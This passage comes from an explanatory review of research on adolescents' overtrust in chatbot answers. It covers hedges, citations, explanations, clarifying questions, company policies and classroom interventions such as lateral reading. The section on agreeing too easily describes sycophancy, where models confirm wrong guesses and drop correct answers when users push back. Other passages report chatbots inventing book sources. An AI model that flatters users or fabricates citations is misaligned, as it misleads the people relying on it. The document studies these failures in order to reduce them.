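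Better confidence didn't lead to better answers on the multiple-choice questions, even in the selected cases, because most participants didn't know enough to replace a doubtful answer with a correct one. Across the multiple-choice experiments, people who overrode the model were right 33% of the time, while the model's answers to those questions were right 39% of the time. A girl who learns that 1871 is doubtful has the same problem unless she can find out the real date, so a hedge works best when it comes with a source where the reader can check the answer.

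### Giving sources

A link lowers *c*, the effort of checking, in the rule for when to check. It can also raise *d*, the share of errors that a check catches, because a good page is independent of the model. But a user may treat the link itself as proof and never open it.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) compared sources with explanations. Three of the researchers also worked on the medical experiment. They asked 308 American adults eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Participants saw answers from a fictional model called Theta, and half of these answers were wrong. Some came with a paragraph of explanation, some with three links, some with both and some with neither. The table shows how often people gave the same answer as Theta.

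| What came with the answer | When Theta was right | When Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

The first row looks odd because the researchers chose questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong, so Theta's wrong answers often matched what participants already believed. Adding sources alone made participants agree more with right answers and less with wrong ones, but they still accepted more than two-thirds of the wrong answers.

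Of the 308 people who had links, 189 didn't click on any. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't open them. People chose whether to click, so the difference may partly reflect greater care among those who did. The links were also unusually good, since the researchers had found them all to be real, relevant and mostly accurate.

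Links can make people trust an answer more even when nobody reads them. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 adults each asked a chatbot ten questions of their own and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The average rating was 7.73 with no citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The site recorded a check if someone merely moved the mouse over a citation number, which revealed the web address, but people did this for fewer than 10% of the answers that had citations.

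The site first got an answer from ChatGPT and then searched Google for pages related to it, so the cited pages weren't the source of the answer. Someone who thinks that chatbots look things up would naturally assume that the page came first. For some participants, the site swapped in pages from other people's questions, so an answer about the moon might cite a page about cooking.

Ding and colleagues give only weak evidence for their conclusion that even random citations raise trust. People trusted answers with random citations less than answers with relevant ones. The paper's statistical model implies that random citations raised trust by only about 0.13 points on a ten-point scale, compared with no citations. The only direct comparison used random citations that people had checked. Those answers scored 7.55, against 7.73 for answers without citations, and the difference could be due to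 chance. The analysis also treats about 3,000 ratings as independent, although each person gave about ten. It is safer to conclude that citations raise trust a little and that few people check where they lead.

In everyday use, chatbots often refer to a source without linking to one. Biswas and Lin looked at 368,644 exchanges in which a user had replied to something checkable. They counted appeals to authority in 31.9% of answers and web addresses in 1.33%, a ratio of about 24 to 1. About two-thirds of the appeals their software flagged were real, which would lower the ratio to about 16 to 1.

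Users more often checked or challenged answers that appealed to authority, expressed uncertainty or contained links, but these associations don't show that those features caused the behavior. A difficult medical question, for example, could make a chatbot hedge and cite research, and also make the user more suspicious. The data can't show whether adding a link to the same answer would have changed what the user did.

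A useful citation appears right after a claim and links to the exact passage that supports it. "Historians agree that the railway arrived in 1871" should count as unsourced. If a chatbot can't find a page that gives the date, it should state that it has no source and not offer a book title.

### Explaining the answer

An explanation can help a user find a mistake by showing the steps as well as the result. If a chatbot solves an equation line by line, a pupil may notice where a minus sign disappeared. But an explanation of a railway's opening date might only add that the line was built to carry coal, which sounds informed but gives the user no way to check the year.

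In the Theta experiment, explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers. People also rated the justification as equally good for both (5.52 out of 7 for right answers and 5.51 for wrong ones, when there were no sources). Explanations also made people less curious. When Theta was right and gave no sources, 71% of people wanted to ask a follow-up question if there was no explanation, but only 28% did if there was one. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that sources make answers easier to check, while explanations may make an answer feel complete without making it easier to judge.

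Length alone can have this effect. In Steyvers and colleagues' experiments, long explanations (typically 64 to 115 words) raised people's confidence more than short ones (typically 24 to 34 words), but made them no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A chatbot that pads its answer about the railway with background on Victorian engineering may make the date it gives more believable without adding any evidence for it.

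Explanations can still be useful. In the Theta experiment, explanations without sources raised agreement by 11 percentage points when Theta was right and by about 5 when it was wrong. People answered 45% of questions correctly with neither explanations nor sources, 48% with explanations, 53% with sources and 52% with both. These figures depend on Theta being wrong half the time. If it had been right 95% of the time and people had agreed with its right and wrong answers at the same rates, they would have answered 65% correctly with neither, 75% with explanations, 71% with sources and 77% with both. These are rough estimates, because people would probably treat a better chatbot differently, but they suggest that a good chatbot should give both explanations and sources. They also suggest that experiments in which the chatbot is often wrong can make explanations look worse than they are.

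For a teenager, the best explanation is probably a short one whose steps she can check herself, such as a calculation or a quotation from a page she can open.

### Exposing inconsistencies

Even someone who knows nothing about the subject can treat a contradiction in an answer as a warning. Three of the twelve explanations that Kim and colleagues generated for Theta's wrong answers happened to contain one. For example, Theta answered that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million, which would put only about half of South Americans in Brazil.

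People agreed with 70% of the wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves, compared with 83% of those whose explanations were consistent. The researchers hadn't planned the contradictions, so the three questions that had them may have differed from the others in other ways. Still, the result fits Chen and colleagues' finding that people agree less with contradictory responses. But the contradictions were a weak warning, because most people agreed with Theta even when its own figures refuted its answer.

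Developers could make contradictions easier to see by having the system generate several answers to the same question and compare them before replying. If the answers gave the dates 1871, 1875 and 1868, the system could show all three and state that it had no reliable date.

Agreement between the answers is weaker evidence, and showing it to users could increase overtrust. Before the Theta experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people answer three questions each with ChatGPT and then try again with follow-up prompts, such as asking it to explain why it might be wrong. People changed their answer in only 3 of 47 cases. Their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in 8, and one reason they gave for feeling more confident was that ChatGPT had repeated its answer. A label such as "five out of five answers agree" could have the same effect, so it would be safer to show users only the disagreements.

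### Asking clarifying questions

A chatbot can misread a question and give a correct answer to a different one. If the girl's town has had two stations, "When did the railway come?" has two possible answers, and the chatbot could ask which station she means. Asking takes little effort and avoids a mistake, but it may also make her feel that the chatbot has understood her and that she can be less careful about its answer.

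Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (*Is That Clear?*, 2026) tested this with 180 adults making everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock. Each decision came with three firm requirements. For half of the participants, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences, and its recommendation followed their answers. For the rest, it gave a recommendation straight away. Everyone saw one recommendation that met all the requirements and two that each broke one. In one case, the lock had to be in place within a week, but the assistant recommended one that took two weeks to arrive.

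Participants who had answered questions accepted 52% of the flawed recommendations unchanged, compared with 39% for those who had not. They also accepted more of the good ones, 76% compared with 61%. Both groups were about equally good at telling good recommendations from flawed ones (d′ of roughly 0.7 and 0.6), so the questions mainly made participants more accepting. Some of this added acceptance was reasonable, because the recommendations now suited their tastes. But they also spent less time reading the recommendations, 55 seconds on average compared with 81.

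The effect was strongest when the flaw was in a part of the decision that the assistant had asked about. Among people who had answered questions, 60% accepted such a recommendation, while 43% accepted one whose flaw was elsewhere. A person who has just told the assistant that she would rather install the lock herself sees that the recommendation reflects this, and may not notice that the delivery date is too late.

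People who had answered clarifying questions did not report higher general trust. A company that tested these questions with a trust survey would have found that people were more satisfied and that their trust hadn't changed, but it would have missed that they scrutinized answers less.

The flaws in this experiment's answers were broken requirements. A pilot study with 21 people had also included a factual error, but only one person caught it, even though the sources contained the correct information. The researchers left factual errors out of the main experiment because people caught them too rarely to reveal a difference between the groups.

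These results suggest that a chatbot should still ask the girl which station she means, but only when her reply would change the answer, and that its answer should then separate what she told it from what it found. For example, "You asked about the first station. I haven't found a source for its opening date" would make it clear that a chatbot can understand her question without having the answer.

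### Sounding like a friend

People tend to believe friends partly because friends care about them and would be embarrassed to mislead them. A chatbot can copy a friend's warmth without having either reason to be accurate. Kim, Xie and Yang (2025), in *I am here for you*, studied this style with 284 pairs of American parents and children aged 11 to 15. (The lead author is Pilyoung Kim, not Sunnie Kim, who led the medical and Theta experiments.)

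Each child read two conversations about a student whose classmates had ignored their ideas for a group project. In the *relational* version, the chatbot wrote things like "I've got your back no matter what happens". In the *transparent* version, the chatbot was kind but explained that AI has no feelings, and it described what students usually experience. Both chatbots encouraged the student to speak to the group.

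The children rated their trust in the relational chatbot at 3.95 on a scale from 1 to 5, and their trust in the transparent one at 3.64. Their ratings of emotional closeness differed more, at 3.62 for the relational chatbot and 2.83 for the transparent one. Of the children who expressed a preference or liked both equally, 67% preferred the relational chatbot and 14% the transparent one. Parents choosing for their children were more divided, with 53% preferring the relational chatbot and 29% the transparent one.

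The children who preferred the relational chatbot tended to have more anxiety and worse family relationships than those who preferred the transparent one. The study can't show whether these difficulties caused their preference.

The difference in trust is weaker evidence of overtrust than it may seem. The children read transcripts and never talked to either chatbot. They rated trust on a single scale from "I cannot trust" to "I can trust", which could mean trusting a chatbot to keep a secret or to get a fact right. The study didn't measure whether they believed anything false. The differences in human-likeness, liking and closeness held up when the researchers accounted for factors such as how much the children used AI, but the researchers don't list trust among the results that held up.

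The two versions also differed in several ways, any of which could have affected trust. The relational chatbot used "I", expressed sympathy and promised to be there, while the transparent one did none of these things and reminded users that it was a machine. The transparent chatbot even cited unnamed research on teamwork, the kind of vague authority that Biswas and Lin often found. A better test of epistemic trust would give teenagers the same true and false claims in both styles, and change one feature at a time.

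Until someone runs that test, it seems sensible to keep the kind wording and drop the false claims. "That sounds frustrating" can comfort a 12-year-old without implying that the chatbot will always be there. A colder chatbot might drive away a child who has nobody else to ask, and there is little evidence that it would make her better at spotting mistakes.

### Agreeing too easily

*Sycophancy*, a chatbot's tendency to agree with its user, causes a more direct problem for accuracy. Training can encourage it because human raters may prefer answers that agree with them. Users don't always notice it, and only half of the participants in Shi and colleagues' study spotted excessive flattery.

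Suppose a pupil has narrowed the railway's arrival down to two equally likely years and asks, "It was 1875, wasn't it?" If the chatbot confirms 95% of right guesses and 10% of wrong ones, a "yes" raises the chance that she is right from 50% to 90%. If it confirms 95% of right guesses but also 80% of wrong ones, a "yes" raises the chance only to 54%, though the reply would look the same to her.

Many people first check an answer by questioning it, but a model's tendency to agree with users also makes this check unreliable. Kim and colleagues note that many studies have found models changing their answers when users challenge them. A pupil who writes "I think that's wrong" and gets an apology with a new date may believe she has caught an error, when her challenge may have replaced a correct date with a wrong one.

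A chatbot that never changed its answers would be no better, because users are sometimes right. The model should change its answer when the user gives it evidence, such as a page from the county archive, and keep it when she only repeats her claim. Developers can measure this by challenging both right and wrong answers, with and without evidence, and counting how often the model changes them. A test that challenged only right answers would give a high score to a model that never corrected its mistakes.

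### What companies do for teenagers

In December 2025, OpenAI added principles for users under 18 to its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. Under these principles, the models should put teenagers' safety first, encourage them to seek support from people offline, treat them neither as small children nor as adults, and set clear expectations about what the AI is. The principles are mostly about safety and relationships, but they could also help with overtrust, since a teacher or parent who talks with a 14-year-old might notice a chatbot's mistake.

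Google has addressed factual answers more directly. When it opened its chatbot, then called Bard, to teenagers in 2023, it announced that a teenager's first factual question would automatically trigger its "double-check" feature, which looks for web pages that support the chatbot's answer. This shows new users that answers need checking, but a single demonstration is easy to forget, and several web pages can repeat the same wrong date.

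Microsoft's *Linguistic uncertainty expressions* offers designers sample phrases for users in general, such as "I am 60% confident that…", citing Kim and colleagues' medical experiment. It warns that attempts to reduce overreliance can backfire and advises designers to test them with a system's actual users. For a homework chatbot, that means testing with teenagers, because the experiments described above on doubt, sources, explanations and clarifying questions all had adult participants.

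### One answer in two versions

Suppose the girl asks when the railway reached her town and how it changed life there. The chatbot has searched the web and is fairly sure of everything except the date. A uniformly hedged answer might read:

> I'm not completely sure, but the railway may have reached your town in 1871. It possibly helped local farms sell fresh milk in the city, and it might have made coal cheaper. The town seems to have grown afterwards. You may want to check this information.

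An answer that marks only the doubtful claim might read:

> The railway let local farms send fresh milk to the city and made coal cheaper, and the town grew afterward. **I'm not sure about the opening date.** The county archive gives 1875 (*link to the record*), but an old guidebook gives 1871. I'd check the archive's record before using either date.

The first version hedges every sentence, so the girl can't tell that the date is shakier than the rest. She might check everything, but she would more likely copy it all or decide that the chatbot is useless. The second version uses one first-person hedge, shows that the sources disagree, and links to the better one. She then has only one thing to check, which should take about a minute.

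The second version works only if the chatbot doubts the right claim. If the farms actually sent wool and the chatbot made up the milk, the confident first sentence becomes more misleading, because a reader who sees doubt about one claim will probably assume the others are safe. She would then check the date, find that the archive confirms it, and copy the sentence about milk with more confidence than before.

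## Teaching adolescents to check answers

A chatbot can mark a doubtful date and link to a county archive, but a pupil still has to open the link. Schools can teach pupils to do that, and also why the date might be wrong. But pupils who learn why chatbots make things up may not check more answers, or check the ones that need checking.

### A two-hour workshop

*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) tested a workshop for pupils aged 13 to 15 at a French middle school. The workshop covered how language models generate text, why they make mistakes and why a fluent answer may still be wrong. The class then discussed faulty answers. Next, small groups received a series of goals, each with a prompt to give the chatbot. They predicted whether the prompt would get a good answer, tried it, judged the result, and improved the prompt or asked a further question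 if needed.

Two days later, 76 of these pupils and 40 who had not attended the workshop worked on six science problems with a chatbot, much as in Abdelghani and colleagues' earlier experiment. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, which pupils could use or replace with their own. Half of the suggested prompts left out information the chatbot needed. (An invented example is asking why one ice cube melted faster than another without mentioning that the first was on a metal plate.) Nobody told the pupils that some prompts were incomplete.

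| | Workshop | No workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Used an incomplete prompt | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Used a complete prompt | 74.4% | 79.2% |
| Asked a follow-up question after using an incomplete prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% |
| Average score on the problems, out of 20 | 11.4 | 10.3 |

All the differences in the table are statistically reliable except the one for complete prompts, so the workshop did not clearly put pupils off good prompts. But it may not have made them much better at telling good prompts from bad ones. Their d′ for this was 0.53, compared with 0.28 for the other pupils, and that difference could be due to chance.

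The workshop seems to have helped more with what pupils did once they had doubts. When pupils without the workshop replaced a complete prompt, their answers scored about 4 points out of 20 lower than when they used it, whereas workshop pupils could replace one without losing marks.

None of this is quite the same as overtrust, because a pupil can use a poor prompt and still distrust the answer. The closest measure is pupils' judgement of whether each answer was correct, and workshop pupils' judgements depended more on whether the prompt was complete. To protect pupils' privacy, Clerc and colleagues did not collect the conversations, so they inferred answer quality from the type of prompt. They also could not see whether a pupil who asked a follow-up question supplied the missing information or just asked "Are you sure?"

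The two groups may have differed from the start. The school assigned whole classes by timetable, and the researchers had no measure of pupils' earlier ability in science. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test, and they may have been less keen or less able than those who took it. Most pupils used GPT-4o mini, but some had to switch to other models when it failed. The researchers did not test the pupils again, so nobody knows whether the new habits lasted.

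Questionnaires would have missed most of the workshop's effect, because pupils' attitudes to chatbots hardly changed. Their ratings of AI and of their own thinking skills also did not robustly predict what they did; the correlations with their scores on the problems were 0.01 and 0.04.

The study can't show that pupils behaved differently because their theory of the chatbot had changed. The workshop combined an explanation with practice, and Clerc and colleagues did not ask pupils what they thought the chatbot was doing. A pupil could learn to fix a vague prompt while still believing that the chatbot looks everything up. Getting better answers might even strengthen that belief, since a librarian also finds better results when a request is clearer.

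### A four-minute text

Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, tested teaching by explanation, with hardly any practice. They gave 36 Estonian students aged 18 and 19 a text about ChatGPT. One group read only a general introduction, while the other also read that ChatGPT predicts the next word, can invent references and historical facts, and sounds confident when it is wrong. The longer text included screenshots of real errors and tips on writing prompts and verifying facts. Students spent a little over four minutes on it.

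Everyone then saw eight maths puzzles with ChatGPT's solutions, half of them wrong. They could accept each solution or solve the puzzle themselves. Students who had read the longer text accepted 48.7% of the wrong solutions, compared with 55.9% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But they also rejected 36.8% of the right solutions, compared with 19.1% in the other group, a statistically significant difference.

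These averages imply that d′ fell from about 0.73 to 0.37. Students with the longer text made about 4.6 good decisions out of eight, and the others made 5.0. This is close to what happened to the invented student who judged 100 answers after a general warning. But the study had only 36 students, so it could have missed a real drop in how often they accepted wrong answers. Puppart and Aru also cite an experiment by Morrill and Noetel in which a five-minute text reduced both kinds of mistake, so short texts don't always backfire.

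Students who took longer over the solutions rejected more of them, whether the solutions were right or wrong. Just telling pupils to slow down might therefore not help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

This study comes closer to testing the effect of a changed theory. Students who read the longer text felt they had learned more about how ChatGPT works, but didn't report learning more about its limits, perhaps because they already knew them. Their decisions didn't improve. It is unclear whether their theories did, because the study didn't test what they had understood, and the explanation could do little to help with the puzzles. Knowing that a model generates text from patterns is a good reason to doubt an unsupported book title, but it doesn't help anyone find the wrong step in a puzzle about clocks.

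Lessons that only encourage distrust have done poorly elsewhere. According to TRR 318, a German research programme, Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau asked people to classify shapes with help from an AI whose advice got worse over time. Urging them to be sceptical did not improve their performance and tended to worsen it. Blanchard and colleagues cite another study in which warning people about AI as a source lowered their general trust in it but did not make its false claims less persuasive.

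### Seeing a chatbot make things up

*ChatGPT-5 in Secondary Education* (Sivenas, 2025) describes a longer course in which students saw ChatGPT-5's errors firsthand. It took about eight hours over three days, with 109 students aged 16 at three Greek high schools. Sivenas had found factual questions that ChatGPT-5 answered wrongly. The students asked it these questions, looked up the correct answers, and then searched for made-up answers on topics they chose.

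In interviews with 36 of the students, many said they would now mainly ask ChatGPT about things they already knew something about, so that they could catch its mistakes. Sivenas calls this *epistemic safeguarding*. It is a sensible reaction to being fooled. It would keep a student from copying an invented date for the railway, but also from asking about new topics such as photosynthesis, which chatbots explain well. A better rule would be to ask about anything she can check.

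Of these students, 21 worried about accuracy. All 21 had read ChatGPT's notice that it can make mistakes, but 20 thought this might mean errors in calculation, not invented facts. That fits the theory that a chatbot looks facts up, since a system that copies from a book could still get its sums wrong. In fact, current models are much better at school maths than at obscure dates. The interviews took place after the lessons, so it is unclear whether students still read the notice this way or were remembering how they had read it before.

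The course had no control group, and Sivenas didn't test whether students became better at accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones. Students' stated plans for using ChatGPT are weak evidence of what they will do, especially just after lessons on made-up answers. Seven of the 36 expected to learn new things from ChatGPT without questioning it, even after watching it invent facts.

Examples of errors are most useful if they belong to a pattern pupils will meet again. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) proposes two measures for choosing which patterns to teach. *Coverage* is the share of the model's errors that fit the pattern. The *error ratio* is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of right answers, counting only answers that fit the pattern. The invented pupil who asked 900 questions about school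 facts and 100 about local history got 49 wrong answers, 40 of them on local history. "Be careful with local history" has a coverage of 82% and an error ratio of 40 to 60, or 0.67. "Be careful with everything" covers every error, but its error ratio is only about 0.05.

Lists of chatbots' weaknesses also go out of date. On a set of school maths problems, Stringham and colleagues found five topics on which GPT-3.5 got at least a third of the answers wrong. The newer GPT-4o had only one such topic, which accounted for 11.2% of its errors.

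In the study by Stringham and colleagues, people who learned a model's weak spots got better at predicting when it would fail, but their final answers with the model's help did not become more accurate. Pupils who rightly distrust an answer still need another source to check it against.

### Lateral reading

Professional fact-checkers leave an unfamiliar website almost at once and open new tabs to look it up in other sources, a practice called *lateral reading*. Most students instead read the page from top to bottom and judge it by its appearance.

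Teachers can teach lateral reading in ordinary lessons. *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet* (Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues, 2021) compared 271 American high school students who had six lessons on it over three months with 228 who had their usual classes. The students who had the lessons improved significantly more at judging online sources. *It doesn't take long to learn how to spot misinformation online* (Andrews, 2022) adds that they doubled their scores but still earned only half the possible points.

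*Instruction Increases Canadian Students' Preference for and Use of Lateral Reading Strategies* (Brodsky, Brooks and colleagues, 2023) measured whether students used these strategies after taking a course called CTRL-F. This larger study followed 2,278 middle and high school students. Before the course, they approved of some of the strategies but rarely used them. Afterwards, they used them more than students in similar classes that had not taken the course. CTRL-F's own page, *The Evidence*, reports that lateral reading rose from 11% to 59% and had not declined six weeks later.

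A single lesson may not be enough. In *Investigating the long-term impact of misinformation interventions in upper secondary education*, Nygren, Efimova and Gesser-Edelsburg (2025) studied 459 Swedish students, some of whom spent about half an hour on a fact-checking workshop and then discussed it with their teacher. Three months later, the students who took the workshop were no better than the control group at judging news posts, and only 13% used a tool such as Google to check them, compared with 15% of the control group. The Canadian course probably did better because it was longer, although its follow-up also came sooner. Some of the Swedish students complained that the questionnaire was too long, which may have discouraged them from checking the posts.

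These studies were about websites and news, and a chatbot's answer needs a slightly different check. Knowing who runs a website can help a reader decide whether to trust it, but knowing that OpenAI runs ChatGPT doesn't help the girl find out when the railway came. She has to check the claim itself, by looking for the date in the county archive and for the book in a library catalogue.

A student checking a chatbot's answer has to recognise an independent source. If she types her question into a search engine and reads the AI summary at the top, she is only checking one model's answer against another's.

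Asking the chatbot for its sources is a riskier habit to teach. Wineburg and Ziv (2025), in *AI Is Trained to Avoid These 3 Words*, describe a pilot study in which students judged a ChatGPT answer that cited nothing. One student was impressed that it "touches on everything you could think of to ask". Wineburg and Ziv are now trying out lessons on prompting a chatbot to cite its sources. This helps if the chatbot searches and the student opens the links. But when the girl with the railway essay asked where the date came from, the chatbot cited an invented book, which made her more confident.

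Classroom materials for checking chatbots' answers already exist. Digital Inquiry Group's *AI Chatbot Claims* combines an explanation of how chatbots produce information with lateral reading, and Mah's *How do I fact-check AI search results?* provides a 60-minute lesson. It is still unclear whether pupils go on to check chatbots' answers at home.

Lateral reading doesn't depend on having the right theory of how chatbots work. A pupil who thinks the chatbot copied the date from a book can still look for the book and discover that it doesn't exist, so the Canadian results can't show that anyone's theory changed. Her theory does affect whether she decides to check the answer and how she interprets the missing book. If she still believes the chatbot looks answers up, she may conclude that the library's catalogue is incomplete.

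### Lessons or a better chatbot

None of these studies compared a lesson with a change to the product, and a rough comparison across them doesn't favour short lessons. The disclaimer that Bo and colleagues tested worked better on the law school logic questions than the Estonian text did on the puzzles, but the participants and tasks differed, and the disclaimer didn't help with the jars.

A change to the product can warn pupils as they read an answer. The line "No web search for this answer" appears next to the invented date, while pupils have to remember a lesson from last term without a prompt. The notice also reaches pupils whose schools teach nothing about chatbots. But pupils can still apply the lesson when they switch to another chatbot, where they won't see the notice.

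Product design and teaching can also make up for each other's weaknesses. A company can put a link next to the date, but most of the adults who saw links in the Theta experiment never clicked on one. A course can train pupils to open them. Teachers need to know which topics a chatbot gets wrong. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* suggests that literacy programmes could use simple reports on a model's expected performance, because few people can interpret a benchmark score.

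### A lesson about the railway

The following sequence takes about two class periods. Students make predictions and practice as in the French workshop, look things up as in the Greek course, and open new tabs as in lateral reading. Nobody has tested the whole sequence.

1. **Predict.** Pupils get ten questions, some about famous facts, such as Einstein's birthday, and some about their own town. For each one they write down how sure they are, from 0 to 100, that the chatbot will be right, and where they think it will get the answer.
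2. **Query.** They ask the chatbot with web search turned off, and request a source for each answer. The teacher should bring saved answers as well, since a current model may get the local dates right or admit that it doesn't know.
3. **Check.** Pupils open a new tab, skip any AI summary, and look for each fact and each book in a source that doesn't depend on the chatbot. They check the right answers too, so that they also learn where checking was unnecessary.
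4. **Explain the error.** The teacher asks why Einstein's birthday was right and the railway date wrong, and how a book that doesn't exist came to have an author. Pupils try their own theories first. The teacher then explains how a model learns facts that many texts repeat and fills gaps with plausible guesses. By this point pupils have a real error that their old theory can't explain.
5. **Predict again.** Pupils see ten new answers, eight right and two wrong, and decide which to accept before checking them. They get a point for each right answer they accept and each wrong one they reject. A pupil who rejects everything scores 2, and one who accepts everything scores 8, so only pupils who can tell the answers apart will do better than that.

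The class should repeat the last step a few weeks later with another subject and with search turned on. The effect of one lesson may fade, and pupils need to see when the look-up theory is partly right.

Researchers could test whether the theory matters by giving some classes the whole sequence and having others spend the fourth step checking more answers. All the pupils would then say where an invented title came from and judge the same new answers, both straight away and three months later. If the classes without the explanation did just as well, schools could leave it out and use the time for practice.
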